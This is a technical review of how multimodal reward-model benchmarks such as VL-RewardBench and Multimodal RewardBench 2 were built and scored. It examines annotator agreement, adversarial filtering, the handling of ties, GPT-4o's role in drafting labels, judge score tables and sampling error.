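$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

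Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It ranged from 0.56 to 0.90 across the pairs of annotators, with a mean of 0.70.

Converting kappa to percent agreement requires knowing how often the annotators chose each option. If they chose between two responses and picked each equally often, chance agreement (p_e) is 0.5. A kappa of 0.70 then means that two annotators agreed on 85% of the samples, and the kappa range corresponds to 78% to 95% agreement. If they had picked one option 90% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.82, and a kappa of 0.70 would mean about 95% agreement.

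An agreement of 85% also gives a rough estimate of how often one annotator is right. If two annotators are each right with probability q, independently, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.85 when q is about 0.92. One such annotator would mislabel about 8% of the pairs, and a majority vote of three would mislabel about 2%. A second round of checking therefore helps considerably, provided that the second checker makes different mistakes from the first.

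That condition is doubtful here because the annotators had refined their guidelines in group discussions until they reached a consensus. Such discussions make annotators more consistent, but they also mean that a questionable rule leads all of them to the same questionable label, which counts as agreement when kappa is calculated. Volkov and colleagues similarly argue that in crowdsourcing, a majority vote reduces random errors but leaves the biases that annotators share.

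The sample also has only 100 cases, so at 85% agreement the standard error of kappa is about 0.07. The agreement figure appears among the statistics of the finished benchmark. If the 100 cases came from that benchmark, the checkers had already discarded the ambiguous pairs, and agreement on all 3,785 pairs would have been lower.

### Labels from authors and labels drafted by GPT-4o

Using authors as annotators has advantages, because they know the source collections, understand what a hallucination is, and have a reason to be careful. But knowing that four models had contradicted every label may have made them more willing to discard doubtful pairs, while their interest in a large and difficult benchmark may have made them more willing to keep them. Without labels from people outside the project, it is hard to say which effect was stronger.

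The choice of annotators probably matters least for hallucinations, where they judge facts such as whether a bench in a photograph has an inscription. It matters more for the 183 general pairs, where one response can be better because it is more helpful. Graduate students in computer science may value different things in a response than other users do.

For the reasoning pairs, GPT-4o drafted each label and wrote a rationale for it. Three authors then reviewed the drafts, and two others checked the result. They discarded a pair if both responses were wrong according to the known answer. If only one was correct, they preferred it. If both were correct, they preferred the response with the more complete and logical reasoning.

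Reviewers kept 318 of the 1,204 candidate pairs (26%). Under the stated rules, they discard a pair only when both responses are wrong, so either the commercial models' responses were both wrong for most pairs or the reviewers also dropped pairs for other reasons.

A draft can influence the person who reviews it. Volkov and colleagues gave their annotators model predictions as an optional reference, without naming the model, but still list as a limitation that the predictions may nudge people toward certain labels. The reviewers of the reasoning pairs faced a stronger nudge because each draft came with an argument in its favour.

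When only one response reaches the known answer, the rule determines the label and GPT-4o's opinion hardly matters. When both do, the reviewer has to decide which reasoning is more complete, and a reviewer without a firm view may accept GPT-4o's draft. The labels on those pairs could therefore favor the kind of explanation GPT-4o rates highly. This is a concern because GPT-4o was also one of the judges tested and scored highest in this category.

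As a simple safeguard, people could label some of the pairs before they see the draft. Comparing those labels with labels made when the draft was visible would measure the draft's influence. With 318 pairs in the set, this would take little work.

In the ImageNet study, Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together do better than either alone. In the case study with GPT-4o, the annotators changed their answers about half the time and were right to keep them the other half. The study recommends several rounds of checking because annotators keep finding cases that the guidelines don't cover.

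### Three paid annotators for each pair

Hu and colleagues started without labels, so there were no existing labeling errors for their filter to select. But because the filter keeps pairs on which judges disagree, it can include pairs that split the judges because neither response is better. Human annotators have to separate these from pairs with a real difference that is hard to see.

For the three generation tasks, three professional annotators from Surge AI independently compared each pair of responses without knowing which model had produced them. Before giving an overall preference, they checked that the prompt made sense, rated each response on four-point scales for qualities such as faithfulness to the instruction, and wrote a short rationale. This takes longer than asking for a preference alone, but it makes annotators look at several aspects of both responses before choosing.

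Hu and colleagues describe the preference scale as having seven points, but they list only six answers. For each response, annotators can choose from three answers saying that it is much better than the other, slightly better, or so nearly equal that they are unsure.

The conversion rule also fits a six-point scale better than a seven-point one. It counts ratings of 1 and 2 as a preference for B, 3 and 4 as a tie, and 5 and above as a preference for A, which is symmetrical on a six-point scale. On a seven-point scale with 4 in the middle, a slight preference for A (5) would count as a preference, while an equally slight preference for B (3) would count as a tie.

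Hu and colleagues removed a pair if any of these conditions held:

- the highest and lowest ratings were more than 4 points apart;
- the average rating lay between 3.0 and 4.0;
- the majority vote was a tie.

The limit on the spread is fairly loose, because on a six-point scale it excludes only pairs that received both a 1 and a 6. If the ratings are 6, 5 and 2, for example, two annotators prefer A, one of them strongly, and the third prefers B. The spread is 4 and the average is 4.3, so the pair stays in with A as the preferred response.

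About 5,900 pairs went to the annotators, and 3,000 remained. That is exactly 1,000 for each task, so the researchers may also have trimmed the set to a round number. The rules probably still removed a large share of the pairs, which suggests that people often had no clear common preference between the responses.

On the remaining pairs, annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, excluding ties. Agreement was 95.3% for image generation, 96.3% for image editing and 95.2% for interleaved text and images. If 95.6% is the share of annotator pairings that agreed, and all three annotators stated a preference, one annotator disagreed with the other two in about one comparison in 15.

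In the reasoning task, three annotators assessed responses one at a time. Hu and colleagues discarded any response on which the three disagreed about the reasoning, so the annotators agree on all that remain. When the rejected response gives a wrong answer, the known answer also determines the preference. Labeling was harder for the 324 pairs with two correct answers, because the annotators had to decide whether a mistake in the reasoning was major or minor.

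### Why 95.6% overstates the human ceiling

Hu and colleagues compare their judges' accuracy with more than 90% for humans. They selected the pairs partly by how well the three annotators agreed, and then measured agreement with the same three people's ratings, so 95.6% may not be the score that a person would get on the benchmark.

Keeping only the pairs on which all annotators agree guarantees 100% agreement, even if the labels are random. If three people labelled each pair by tossing a coin, without looking at the images, all three would still agree on about a quarter of the pairs.

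For a milder example, suppose that 600 of 1,000 pairs have an obvious winner and 400 are toss-ups. Keeping only unanimous pairs would leave all 600 clear ones and about 100 toss-ups, and measured agreement would again be 100%. A fourth person who judged the same 700 pairs would agree with the labels on the 600 clear ones and about 50 of the toss-ups, or 93% of the pairs. The 93% is the right figure to compare with a judge's accuracy, because neither the fourth person nor the judge helped set the labels.

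Hu and colleagues' rules don't require unanimity, so the example doesn't show how large the effect is in their data. The three votes also may not have been fully independent. The annotation company ran automatic checks for disagreement, and human reviewers then compared related tasks and corrected judgments where they thought it necessary. These corrections may well improve the labels, but they also raise agreement.

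The disagreement filter, by contrast, lowered agreement because it had already removed pairs with an obvious winner, on which people would have agreed easily. The 95.6% agreement rate therefore doesn't show how often people agree about images in general, either.

The best judges may still be below human level. A new annotator might agree with the labels 90% of the time, and most judges in the paper scored well below that. But when a judge scores in the high eighties, it matters whether people agree with the labels 88% or 95% of the time, and the only way to find out is to have new annotators judge the finished pairs.

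### What goes missing with the ties

Both benchmarks remove pairs that people consider equally good. This makes accuracy easier to interpret, since every remaining pair is supposed to have one right answer, but neither benchmark can show how a judge handles ties.

Li and colleagues removed correct responses that differ only in style, which are the pairs most likely to reveal whether a judge prefers the longer of two equally good responses. This preference hardly matters for Best-of-N, because picking either response does no harm. In reinforcement learning, however, a reward model that gives the longer response a higher score will push the chat model toward longer responses. In an evaluation, a judge with a similar bias will credit the wordier chat model with wins that it has not earned.

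*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) keeps ties in its benchmark, Omni-RewardBench, which has 3,725 comparisons in nine tasks covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each comparison comes with a written criterion, and the label marks which response is better by that criterion or marks them as equal. A criterion helps resolve ties caused by vagueness, because two people who disagree about which answer is better overall may agree about which is more detailed.

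Three doctoral students, who were also authors, labelled every comparison. They discarded 23% of the instances because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the annotators' preferences conflicted. Preferences conflict when annotators see a difference but disagree about which option is better, whereas in a tie they agree that there is no difference. Jin and colleagues could remove conflicts and keep ties, while Hu and colleagues removed both.

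Jin and colleagues tested models in two settings. In one, they left out the ties and asked for the better response. In the other, they kept the ties and allowed "tie" as an answer. A scalar model almost never gives two responses exactly the same score, so Jin and colleagues counted a tie whenever the scores differed by less than a threshold. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself, which slightly inflates the accuracy of scalar models.

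Average accuracy was 67.3% without ties and 56.7% with them. Jin and colleagues describe the setting with ties as more challenging, but part of the drop occurs because a random guess among three possible answers is right only a third of the time.

A better comparison is with a judge that never declares a tie. The accuracies that Jin and colleagues report for each task imply that 441 of the 3,725 labels (12%) are ties. For questions about an image with text responses, the task closest to VL-RewardBench, 98 of 528 labels (19%) are ties. The models averaged 68.6% accuracy on the 430 comparisons with a clear winner. If they had given the same answers to those comparisons and never declared a tie, they would have scored 55.8% on all 528. They scored 55.5% with the option to declare a tie.

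On average, the models gained nothing from being able to say that two responses were equal, because they lost about one correct preference for every tie they recognised. Some did a little better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, scored 63.8% on this task, compared with the 62.1% it would have reached by ignoring ties.

Including ties can also separate judges whose scores are otherwise close. On the tasks both models attempted, Mistral-Small-3.1 was 1.3 points ahead of InternVL2.5-26B-MPO without ties and 4.3 points ahead with them. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL led the 32-billion-parameter version by 0.1 points without ties but trailed it by 1.5 points with them.

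Keeping ties creates a problem, because the line between a tie and a slight preference is uncertain. Hu and colleagues' scale combines "unsure" and "negligibly better" into one option, and annotators may differ in how readily they choose it. ImageNet offers a partial precedent. Volkov and colleagues found that a third of the images contain objects from more than one class, so they recorded every prominent class and accepted any of them as correct. Preference pairs need a different scoring rule, because accepting either answer on a tie would give every judge the point. A benchmark could instead report how often a judge favours the longer response, or the first one shown, on pairs that people consider equal.

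## How do judges score, and how much of the difficulty comes from the selection?

In the first VL-RewardBench results, from November 2024, no judge reached 70%. Li and colleagues tested 16 vision-language models, from the 4.2-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-Vision to commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model judged every pair five times, and the scores below use its majority verdict.

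| Judge | Macro average | Overall | General | Hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 62.5 | 67.2 | 50.8 | 72.5 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 65.8 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 70.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 55.3 | 57.6 | 47.8 | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 53.9 | 56.2 | 42.6 | 57.3 | 61.7 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 53.6 | 55.3 | 43.4 | 55.0 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | 45.2 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 41.1 | 59.0 |
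| GPT-4o-mini | 44.8 | 41.5 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 58.2 |
| NVLM-D-72B | 44.1 | 40.1 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 62.0 |
| Molmo-72B | 43.7 | 44.1 | 33.9 | 42.3 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 43.0 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 58.0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 42.8 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 56.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 40.4 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 25.9 | 59.9 |
| Molmo-7B | 39.7 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 31.8 | 56.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 36.5 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 20.1 | 57.1 |
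| Phi-3.5-Vision | 35.7 | 28.2 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.9 | 28.3 | 31.6 | 19.1 | 51.1 |

GPT-4o's overall accuracy is 65.8% in the paper's table but 65.4% in its abstract. This report uses the table's figure, although weighting the three category scores by size gives 65.6%. The macro averages are safer to compare because they match the category scores.

Eleven of the 16 judges have a macro average below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. Every judge scored above 50% on the reasoning pairs, which did not go through the filter of four small models. Only Gemini-1.5-Pro scored above 50% on the general pairs, and five judges did on the hallucination pairs.

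### The same judges on randomly drawn pairs

To find out how much of this difficulty came from the filter, Li and colleagues ran six of the judges on pairs drawn at random from the same five preference collections. They used two random sets, one with equal numbers of pairs from each collection and one with the same mix of collections as the filtered part of the benchmark.

| Judge | Random, equal numbers | Random, benchmark's mix | Filtered pairs |
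|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 95.5 | 95.2 | 61.6 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 95.3 | 96.0 | 53.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 70.2 | 67.3 | 38.3 |
| Molmo-7B | 59.6 | 62.8 | 31.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.1 | 66.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 68.6 | 66.5 | 25.3 |

The last column matches the mean of each judge's general and hallucination scores, so the comparison leaves out the reasoning pairs. Changing the mix of collections moved scores by about 3 points at most, while filtering lowered them by 29 to 42 points. So nearly all the difficulty of these pairs comes from the selection rather than the kinds of question in the source collections.

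The filter was meant to make the benchmark harder, but that doesn't make the difficulty artificial. Gemini-1.5-Pro was not one of the four small models used for filtering. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, it should have kept its usual accuracy of about 95% on the filtered pairs and misjudged about 45 of the 932. Its category scores imply that it misjudged 296.

Leftover labelling errors can't explain the whole difference. If 16% of the filtered labels were still wrong, which is the highest of the illustrative estimates above, a judge with a true accuracy of 95% would score 81%, but Gemini-1.5-Pro scored only 68% on the filtered pairs when each pair counts equally. This is the best evidence for Li and colleagues' hypothesis that pairs on which several small models fail are also hard for larger models from other families.

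Gemini-1.5-Pro's score of 68% does not mean that it was wrong about a third of ordinary comparisons. With an error rate of just under 5%, it would disagree with roughly 4,800 labels in a source pool of 100,000 pairs, so the benchmark contains about 6% of these disagreements. Many of the others probably involve wrong labels, and the rest are errors that at least one small model avoided.

Li and colleagues also argue that filtering separates judges better. On the random sets, the two Gemini models scored within a point of each other, and the leader varied by set. On the filtered pairs, Gemini-1.5-Pro led by 7.9 points, which made the benchmark more useful than the random sets for comparing models at this level.

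The benefit is less clear for the four open models. Their scores already spanned 10.6 points on the set with equal numbers from each collection, compared with 13 points after filtering. Their order also changed, with Molmo-7B rising from last place to second and Qwen2-VL-7B falling from second place to last. Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the models used for filtering, so its fall is weak evidence of poor judgement.

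### Why so many scores are below 50%

The filter let a pair into the benchmark only if Qwen2-VL-7B got it wrong in at least two of three attempts. If the model gave the same verdict every time, it would score 0% on the filtered pairs, however well it judged other pairs.

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 31.6% on the general pairs and 19.1% on the hallucination pairs because some of its verdicts changed when it judged the pairs again. Li and colleagues used sampling settings that leave little randomness in the output, so many of these changes probably came from the order of the responses. As a rough model, suppose that Qwen2-VL-7B always gets some of the selected pairs wrong and has an even chance of getting each of the others right. Its scores would then mean that it consistently fails on 62% of the hallucination pairs and 37% of the general pairs.

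A filter model's score on the filtered pairs therefore measures how often it gives a different answer than it gave during filtering. This is partly true of LLaVA-OneVision-7B as well, because the version in the results is closely related to the one in the filter. These two models each scored about 41 points lower on the filtered pairs than on the random set with the benchmark's mix, while InternVL2-8B and Molmo-7B scored 29 and 31 points lower. Being in the filter, or being closely related to a model in it, seems to have lowered scores by about 10 extra points.

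This does not explain why GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5% on hallucination pairs, or why Pixtral-12B scored 25.9%. Neither model was used to filter the examples, yet both scored so far below chance that they must tend to choose the wrong response.

A habit that these judges share with the filter models could produce this result. Suppose that the more specific response is the better one in two thirds of the source pool, and that a judge always chooses it. The judge is right on 67% of randomly drawn pairs. Filter models with the same habit fail only on the remaining third, so only those pairs enter the benchmark. The judge scores zero on them with no change in its ability, even if it is unrelated to any filter model.

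One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. The question is how many sinks and mirrors a public restroom has. The preferred response gives three of each. The rejected response gives two sinks and four mirrors, and also mentions sensor taps and hand dryers. Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama-3.2-90B and Claude-3.5-Sonnet all chose the rejected response, and Claude's explanation praised its extra details.

Qwen2-VL-72B's errors on these pairs are systematic, which is more informative than Li and colleagues' description of it as struggling to surpass random guessing. Reversing every verdict of a judge that scores 33% on hallucination pairs would raise its score on them to 67%, but would probably make its judgements on ordinary pairs much worse.

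The selection may also explain an odd result with repeated voting. Taking the majority of several verdicts usually helps a model, but going from one vote to five lowered the macro average of Qwen2-VL-72B by 1.7 points and of Molmo-72B by 2.6. GPT-4o did improve, from 60.3% with one vote to 62.7% with seven. Li and colleagues infer that voting may not carry over well from text to visual judgement.

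But voting strengthens whichever tendency a judge already has on a pair. If its verdicts are independent, taking the majority of five raises its accuracy from 60% to 68% on a pair it usually gets right, but lowers it from 40% to 32% on a pair it usually gets wrong. More votes should therefore lower a judge's score on a benchmark full of pairs it usually gets wrong, even if they would help on ordinary pairs.

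### What filtering did to tests of language understanding

Researchers met the same problem earlier in text-only tests. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) investigated it most directly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They varied the filter model and measured the effect on other models' scores and rankings.

Two of the four datasets, MNLI and SNLI, test natural language inference, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The 18 models had 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters and came from families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each was used in turn as the adversary, the model that filters the test, and each was also evaluated on every filtered test.

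The filter was an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite:

1. The adversary, after training on a small part of the data, turns each example into a list of numbers that represents its content.
2. The algorithm trains many simple classifiers on these numbers, each with a different random part of the training examples.
3. It removes a test example if the share of classifiers that predict its label correctly reaches a threshold τ.
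4. It repeats the procedure on what remains until few training examples qualify for removal.

For a test example i with label y_i, the quantity that decides its removal is

$$\tilde p(i) = \frac{\text{number of classifiers that predict } y_i}{\text{number of classifiers that make a prediction for } i}.$$

AFLite removes examples that are easy for the adversary, much as Li and colleagues removed pairs that any small model judged correctly. Their filter was stricter, keeping under 4% of the source pool.

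Filtering made the tests harder for all the models, and stronger adversaries made them harder than weaker ones did. Most models scored 80% to 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a large DeBERTa model, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. The results support Li and colleagues in that examples chosen with one model were also difficult for models of other kinds.

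The rankings were less stable. They changed with the choice of adversary, most of all on MNLI and SNLI with strong adversaries. Phang and colleagues suggest that close scores explain some of this. On the hardest filtered versions of those two datasets, all models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

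A model also ranked lower when the adversary came from the same pretrained model. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, nearly all dropped several places, and none rose. The tested model and the adversary had separate final training, so the disadvantage must have come largely from their shared pretraining. This matters for VL-RewardBench because it suggests that a filter can penalise a model that was not used in it but shares its pretraining with one that was.

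Five crowdworkers had labelled each MNLI and SNLI test example, and the stronger the adversary, the less they agreed on the examples that remained after filtering. Those examples could be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Li and colleagues' human check addresses this problem, but AFLite has no comparable step.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in tests where people write questions to fool a particular model. ANLI, a test of natural language inference, was built in three rounds, with RoBERTa-Large as the target in the second and third. In those two rounds, most models scored at chance, and RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Phang and colleagues tested only two target models, so they treat this evidence as tentative.

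They do not reject adversarial tests, but they advise researchers to evaluate a wide range of models and not to use the adversary to measure a test's difficulty. They also suggest filtering with several different models. This might spread the disadvantage across them, but it would cost more and would still select examples that people disagree about.

Li and colleagues followed much of this advice. They used four filter models and tested judges from many families. But they kept only pairs that all four filter models got wrong, which puts each of those models at the largest possible disadvantage. Using several filter models in this way makes the test fairer only to models that weren't used as filters. The results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a filter model, are therefore little guide to the benchmark's difficulty, and the evidence that it is hard comes from judges such as Gemini-1.5-Pro, Claude-3.5-Sonnet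 and Llama-3.2-90B.

### Do larger relatives inherit the disadvantage?

Two filter models are built on the 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2, and three of the largest open judges in the results are built on the 72-billion-parameter version. If judges built on Qwen2 share these filter models' errors, the three should score lower on the filtered pairs, relative to their scores on the reasoning pairs, than a judge of similar size built on another language model.

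| Judge | Language model | Mean of general and hallucination | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Qwen2 | 35.5 | 58.0 |
| NVLM-D-72B | Qwen2 | 35.3 | 62.0 |
| Molmo-72B | Qwen2 | 38.1 | 54.9 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | Llama 3 | 50.0 | 61.7 |

NVLM-D-72B and Llama-3.2-90B scored nearly the same on reasoning but almost 15 points apart on the filtered pairs. Phang and colleagues' results would predict this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one comparison model, and Llama-3.2-90B may simply be better at spotting hallucinations.

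Small models outside the Qwen2 family also did badly. On the same average of the two filtered categories, Phi-3.5-Vision scored 25.2%, no better than Qwen2-VL-7B, while Pixtral-12B scored 30.8% and Llama-3.2-11B 35.9%. GPT-4o-mini scored 38.1%, the same as Molmo-72B. Shared ancestry therefore can't be the main reason the pairs are hard, though it may still explain part of the gap between the large Qwen2-based judges and their competitors.

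The random-pair control could separate the two explanations, but its six judges did not include a large Qwen2-based model. If Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-90B scored about the same on random pairs, the selection would probably explain the gap between them on the benchmark. A more thorough test would be to repeat the selection with small models from other families and see whether Qwen2-VL-72B moves up.

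### GPT-4o's part in the reasoning pairs

Three of the judges had written the responses in the reasoning pairs, and one of them, GPT-4o, had also drafted the preference labels. GPT-4o scored 70.5% on these pairs, ahead of Gemini-1.5-Pro at 64.2% and Claude-3.5-Sonnet at 62.3%.

Writing responses did not by itself clearly give a model an advantage, since GPT-4o-mini also wrote responses and scored only 58.2%. GPT-4o's role in drafting the labels is the more plausible source of bias, because Li and colleagues' guidelines allowed annotators to consult its verdict when both responses were correct.

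A picture of the annotation tool shows how this could work. The question asks which geopolitical model a map represents, and both responses correctly name Mackinder's Heartland-Rimland model. In its draft, GPT-4o prefers the second response because that response explains that the Heartland is central Eurasia and why the region matters. The annotator could accept this preference or mark the responses as differing only in style. If the annotator accepts it, GPT-4o is scored as correct when it acts as a judge and prefers the same response.

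Suppose 64 of the 318 pairs have two correct answers, and GPT-4o agrees with its own earlier preferences on 90% of them instead of the 64% it would otherwise get. It would gain about 17 pairs, or 5 points on the reasoning category, which is most of its lead over Gemini-1.5-Pro.

GPT-4o's lead on reasoning may also be genuine, because it came second on both the general and the hallucination pairs, where it did not draft the labels. The issue matters little for the benchmark as a whole but affects first place. If GPT-4o had only equalled Gemini-1.5-Pro on reasoning, its macro average would have been 60.3%, leaving a gap of 2.2 points at the top instead of a near-tie. Reporting GPT-4o's accuracy separately for pairs with one correct answer and pairs with two would show whether the drafted labels helped it.

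### Scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2

Hu and colleagues tested newer judges about a year later. They gave each judge every pair in both orders and counted both verdicts toward its accuracy. Nine of the 15 judges in their main results had also been filter models.

| Judge | Filter model | Text to image | Image editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | No | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
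| GPT-5 | Yes | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | No | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 63.1 | 66.5 | 69.4 | 57.5 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | No | 62.0 | 64.8 | 69.0 | 55.9 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | No | 59.4 | 61.7 | 61.5 | 54.6 | 59.3 |
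| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | No | 59.1 | 64.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | No | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 58.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 56.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Yes | 51.7 | 51.0 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 50.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on every task. GPT-4o, then still a common judge for other benchmarks, averaged 59.7% and scored close to chance on the reasoning task. Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier multimodal models.

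No judge scored far below 50% on any task, and the models used for filtering did not score as badly as Qwen2-VL-7B had on VL-RewardBench. This is because disagreement filtering ran before the pairs had labels, so it could not select the pairs that a particular judge got wrong.

It is harder to establish how much the filter lowered the scores. Li and colleagues scored judges on random sets that mixed dropped and kept pairs, but nobody can do the same here without human labels for the dropped pairs.

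The filter could still favour judges that were not part of it. It dropped only pairs on which at least 17 of the 18 verdicts agreed, so the filter models almost always sided with the majority on those pairs. An outside judge might have disagreed with the majority more often, and usually been wrong when it did, but those errors aren't counted because the pairs were removed.

Suppose filtering removed half of all candidate pairs, and the majority of filter models was right on 98% of the removed pairs. If an outside judge agreed with that majority on 95% of them, it would score 93% on the removed pairs, while a filter model would score about 98%. If both scored 72% on the remaining pairs, they would look equal on the benchmark, although the filter model would be 2.4 points better over all the candidates.

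On the three generation tasks, which used the disagreement filter, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5 by an average of 2.3 points, so an effect of this size could account for that lead. But Gemini 3 Pro is a strong judge and may have agreed with the majority as often as GPT-5 did. It also led by 9.3 points on reasoning, which didn't use the filter, so its first place overall doesn't depend on the filter. The order of Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash might well depend on it, since they are only half a point apart.

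GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged some of their own responses on the reasoning task, while Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models wrote none. Favouring its own style doesn't help a judge choose between two responses from the same model, so these pairs offer a partial check for self-preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 70.5% of same-model reasoning pairs and 65.4% of the others, which could mean that preferences between models misled it. GPT-5 showed no such drop, scoring 68.4% on same-model pairs and 70.8% on the others. With only about 250 same-model pairs, a difference of 5 points could be chance.

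### How large is the sampling error?

A benchmark is a sample, and another sample from the same selection process would give somewhat different scores. For an accuracy p on n pairs, an approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a judge with 65% accuracy on all 1,250 pairs of VL-RewardBench, the 95% margin of error is 2.6 points either way. At the same accuracy, the margin is about 7 points for the 183 general pairs, 5 for the 318 reasoning pairs and 3.4 for the 749 hallucination pairs. The macro average is noisier than overall accuracy, with a margin of about 3.1 points for GPT-4o.

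The 0.1-point difference between Gemini-1.5-Pro and GPT-4o is therefore too small to show that either is the better judge. Their gap in overall accuracy is larger, at 1.4 points or about 18 pairs, but it is still weak evidence. Since both judged the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagreed affect the comparison. If there were 250 of these, Gemini-1.5-Pro would have been right on 134 and GPT-4o on 116, and 250 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time.

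Lower in the ranking, six judges from InternVL2-8B to Llama-3.2-11B have macro averages within 2.4 points of each other, so their order is uncertain. The gap of more than 8 points between this group and the five leading judges is much too large to be sampling error.

A judge's score also varies with how researchers run it. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini with 12 combinations of the settings that control randomness in its output. Its macro average ranged from 43.2% to 47.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.45 points. That range is wide enough to move GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to ninth, though Li and colleagues regard the variation as minor.

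On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the margin of error is about 2.8 points for a single task and 1.4 for the average of all four, counting each pair once because its two verdicts are not independent. Gemini 3 Pro's average lead of 4.1 points over GPT-5 exceeds this margin, but GPT-5's lead of 1.3 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro does not. Hu and colleagues also report two scores for Qwen3-VL-235B on interleaved generation that differ by 2.3 points, 69.0% in their main results and 66.7% in a breakdown by source.

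These margins cover only random variation in which examples were drawn under one selection rule. They do not include the effect of choosing other filter models, which reordered the rankings in Phang and colleagues' experiments.

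## Which weaknesses do the hard examples expose?

Li and colleagues and Hu and colleagues broke down judges' errors on the hard pairs to learn why they occur, which an overall score doesn't show. Li and colleagues attribute the errors to poor perception of the image, and both groups found that repeated voting helps most judges little. Hu and colleagues also report that judges favour responses that contain images and have trouble separating two outputs of the same model. Some of these findings are better supported than others, largely because of how the pairs were chosen for the benchmarks.

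### Perception against reasoning

Li and colleagues tagged 895 of the filtered pairs with the kind of mistake in the rejected response. For each kind, they calculated the share of pairs that a judge got wrong. They treated the 318 reasoning pairs as one more kind.

Li and colleagues conclude that visual perception is the main bottleneck. GPT-4o-mini was wrong on 67.9% of the existence pairs, in which the rejected response is mistaken about whether something is in the image. Qwen2-VL-7B was wrong on 80.9% of the recognition pairs, which involve text, positions, scenes or faces. The average error rate on the reasoning pairs was only 41.8%. On their project page, *VLRewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), they advise developers to improve perception first.

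Every tagged pair is in the benchmark because all four filter models contradicted its label, whereas the reasoning pairs could be included without any judge failing on them. A comparison between the two groups therefore partly measures the effect of the filter. This is clearest for the 80.9% figure, because Qwen2-VL-7B was itself a filter model.

The control with random pairs shows how much the filter affects error rates. The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got wrong, and the filtered column pools the general and hallucination pairs.

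| Judge | Random pairs, benchmark's mix | Filtered pairs | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 4.8 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 4.0 | 42.7 | 41.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.7 | 60.0 | 41.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 37.2 | 68.3 | 43.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 33.4 | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 33.5 | 78.4 | 48.9 |

Without the filter, all six judges made fewer mistakes on the general and hallucination collections than on the reasoning pairs. With the filter, all except Gemini-1.5-Pro made more. The order of difficulty that Li and colleagues report therefore depends on how the examples were selected. The unfiltered results don't prove that reasoning is the real bottleneck, since the reasoning questions come from demanding tests and a random hallucination pair may be trivial.

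The pattern is weak or absent among the strongest judges, even after filtering. Gemini-1.5-Pro got 27.5% of the hallucination pairs wrong, compared with 35.8% of the reasoning pairs. Li and colleagues put error rates on existence and recognition above 67%, but this can't be true of GPT-4o. Its category scores imply about 336 mistakes on the 932 filtered pairs. Even if all of them were on the 531 existence pairs, its error rate there would be 63%.

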